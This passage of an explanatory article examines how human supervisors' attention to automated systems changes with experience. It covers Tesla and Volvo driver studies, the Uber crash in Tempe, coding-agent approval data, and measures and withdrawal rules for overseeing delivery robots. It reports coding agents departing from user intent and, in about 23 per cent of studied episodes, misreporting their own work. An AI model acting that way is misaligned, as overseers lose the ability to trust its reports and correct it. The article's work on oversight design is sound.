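A follow-up with 29 other drivers didn't find the same increase in every group. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a group that was about as distracted in the first two weeks as in the last two, but was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. At that rate, nearly a third of sudden faults would occur while the driver was doing something else. Each group had only about ten drivers, so one or two people could have changed its result.

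Another study followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot, which reminds drivers to pay attention and escalates its warnings if they don't respond. The trade site Electronics360 reports that drivers learned to stop the warnings from escalating, and many used this skill to do other things. An operator who saw fewer serious warnings might conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

The design of the controls may also affect whether people step in. Some cars turn off their automation whenever the driver steers, while others keep it on. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars kept it on were 40 to 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in worrying situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. The other drivers may hesitate to steer because restarting the system is a nuisance. A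 robot's supervisor might similarly hesitate to correct a route if every correction cancelled the delivery.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from video and the car's data:

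| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The safety driver looked down towards the place where she had put her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's system detected the pedestrian, but it never classified her as one |
| 3.9 | The car came out of a curve, and an attentive driver could have been expected to see her |
| 1.2 | The system recognised an imminent collision and held back from braking for one second, a delay meant to limit false alarms |
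| 1 | The safety driver looked up |
| 0.2 | The system sounded an alarm and began to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver started to steer |

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concludes that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

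Uber banned phones and had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The company couldn't document how often they checked. It had caught 18 other drivers using phones in the preceding year, so it knew the ban wasn't enough. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos, and she had received a reward for her performance.

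A supervisor could have discovered the problem by checking ten random moments in the video of the trip. The chance of seeing her look down at least once would have been $1-0.66^{10}$, or about 98 per cent. One downward glance proves little, but the supervisor would have seen three or four on average, which is reason enough to watch the rest of the video.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Both decisions made the remaining driver's attention more important, but nobody was regularly checking it.

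The NTSB calls the driver's long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times. But investigators analysed her glances on only one trip, so it isn't known whether her attention had declined over time or had always been poor.

### Does checking fall as trust rises?

Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner assumes that it does. The records from actual use give mixed results:

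| Record | Change over time |
|---|---|
| Full automatic approval in Claude Code | Rose from about 20 to over 40 per cent of sessions |
| Interruptions in Claude Code | Rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns |
| Interruptions in the open-source sessions | No clear change |
| Planted dangerous commands refused | Fell from about 17 to 5 per cent within a session |
| Disengagement in the first Volvo study | More than doubled in a month |
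| Distraction in one group of the Volvo follow-up | No change, but over 30 per cent throughout |

These records measured how people's behaviour changed with experience, not trust directly, so the planner's assumption could still hold for a particular supervisor. But a designer can't assume that a supervisor watches less after months of use, or that a supervisor whose behaviour hasn't changed watches enough.

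The planner also represents oversight with a single number, the monitoring probability $\omega(i)$, which can't describe both changes when a coding-agent user approves fewer actions in advance but interrupts more often. For a delivery robot, an operator would need separate rates for inspecting plans, watching deliveries and reviewing them afterwards. These rates should also be specific to each supervisor. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with only 2 per cent for differences between types of work.

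### What an operator should track

An operator, meaning the organisation that runs the robots, needs several measures because each can look good while oversight gets worse.

The first thing to monitor is how often people check tasks at each level of possible harm. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes the aim as letting low-risk actions run freely and stopping higher-risk ones for review. The overall rate of checking can rise even when people check fewer of the high-risk tasks. Suppose a hospital's robots make 950 coffee deliveries and 50 medicine deliveries a month, and supervisors check 40 per cent of the coffee and 80 per cent of the medicine. If they later check 50 per cent of the coffee and 20 per cent of the medicine, the overall rate rises from 42 to 48.5 per cent, although most medicine now goes unchecked.

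People don't necessarily check more when the stakes are higher. For most types of action, the 65 developers in the survey who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. The planted commands also showed that a recorded approval doesn't mean anyone read the request. The operator should count a check only if some evidence shows that the person looked, such as a correct answer about the route.

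Measuring the share of deviations that supervisors notice requires knowing how many occurred. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, identified 16,118 episodes in 20,574 coding sessions in which an agent departed from what its user had asked for or meant. Among episodes whose ending appeared in the log, the agent corrected itself after the user objected in 91 per cent and without an objection in only 3 per cent. The study could count only the episodes that users objected to, so these figures do not show that users catch nearly everything. The number of episodes per user message fell over time, which could mean that the agents improved or that users noticed fewer of their deviations.

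An operator can get a better estimate by having someone else review a random sample. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 of 1,000 deliveries and finds ten deviations, three of which the supervisor had reported. The best estimate is that the supervisor sees 30 per cent of deviations, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 65 per cent. The reviewer shouldn't rely only on the robot's reports, since about 23 per cent of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found involved an agent misreporting its own work. A robot's log can also be wrong because the robot misidentified something. Uber's system recorded the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, so a search of its log for pedestrians would have missed her.

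Response times depend on when the clock starts. The safety driver in Tempe began to steer about one second after she looked up, but almost 5.6 seconds after the system had detected the pedestrian. Average response times also leave out faults that nobody noticed. If a supervisor stops five faults within 20 seconds each and misses another five, the average is still no more than 20 seconds. A more useful measure is the share of all known faults that someone stopped before they could do harm. For a robot that crosses a laboratory in a minute, this measure would count only interventions made within that minute.

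Finally, the operator can record the share of interventions that prove right. This share can rise when supervisors watch less closely. Suppose there are 12 faults in a month. One supervisor stops the robot 20 times and is right 10 times, while another stops it only 3 times and is right each time but misses the other 9 faults.

A low score doesn't always mean a check is bad, either. Anthropic's checking model wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions in internal use. If one action in 500 were dangerous and the model caught 83 per cent of those, then out of 10,000 actions it would block about 17 dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. Only 29 per cent of its interventions would be right, yet it would prevent most of the harm. When a supervisor stops the robot on the 6-unit route, only a separate test of the route can show whether the supervisor was right.

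### When to withdraw the freedom to deviate

The operator should decide in advance what will send the robot back to its expected plans:

| What happens | What the robot may no longer do | What has to happen before it may do so again |
|---|---|---|
| It deviates without reporting it, or uses a route nobody approved | Deviate at all, including other robots with the same software | Engineers find the cause, fix it and repeat the tests |
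| Supervisors miss too many planted faults | Deviate unwatched under those supervisors | They catch new planted faults at the agreed rate |
| The log or camera fails | Deviate unwatched | The record works again, and someone has investigated the gap |
| The software, the building or the people nearby change | Use the routes that the change affects | The routes pass new tests |

The operator needs to set how many missed planted faults are too many. Suppose the operator requires supervisors to catch half of them, plants one a week, and withdraws the robot's freedom after five misses in a row. A supervisor who catches half will trigger this rule by chance about once every 62 weeks. One who catches only a tenth will trigger it after about seven weeks. If seven weeks is too long given the possible harm, the operator can plant faults more often.

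False alarms are acceptable here because returning to the expected plan does little harm. In the repeated coffee delivery, it adds an average of 2.2 units of plan cost per delivery, and the coffee still arrives. If the expected plan is dangerous or far less efficient, the operator could instead let the robot use its own route while someone watches.

Auto mode in Claude Code applies a simple rule of this kind. After the checking model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person for approval. This rule catches an agent that keeps trying after being blocked, but it can't respond to dangerous actions that the model fails to block. It also doesn't show whether the person who takes over will pay attention, so the operator still needs to plant faults to test this.

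Before the robot gets its freedom back, supervisors have to show that they would catch a deviation, and the operator has to fix whatever went wrong. A run of uneventful deliveries isn't a good reason to restore it, because the robot is following its expected plans during that time, and steady performance made people miss faults in the flight-simulator experiments.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash. A week later, Arizona suspended the company's permission to test there. Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour instead of 45. Each car again carried two people, and Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system immediately alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor.
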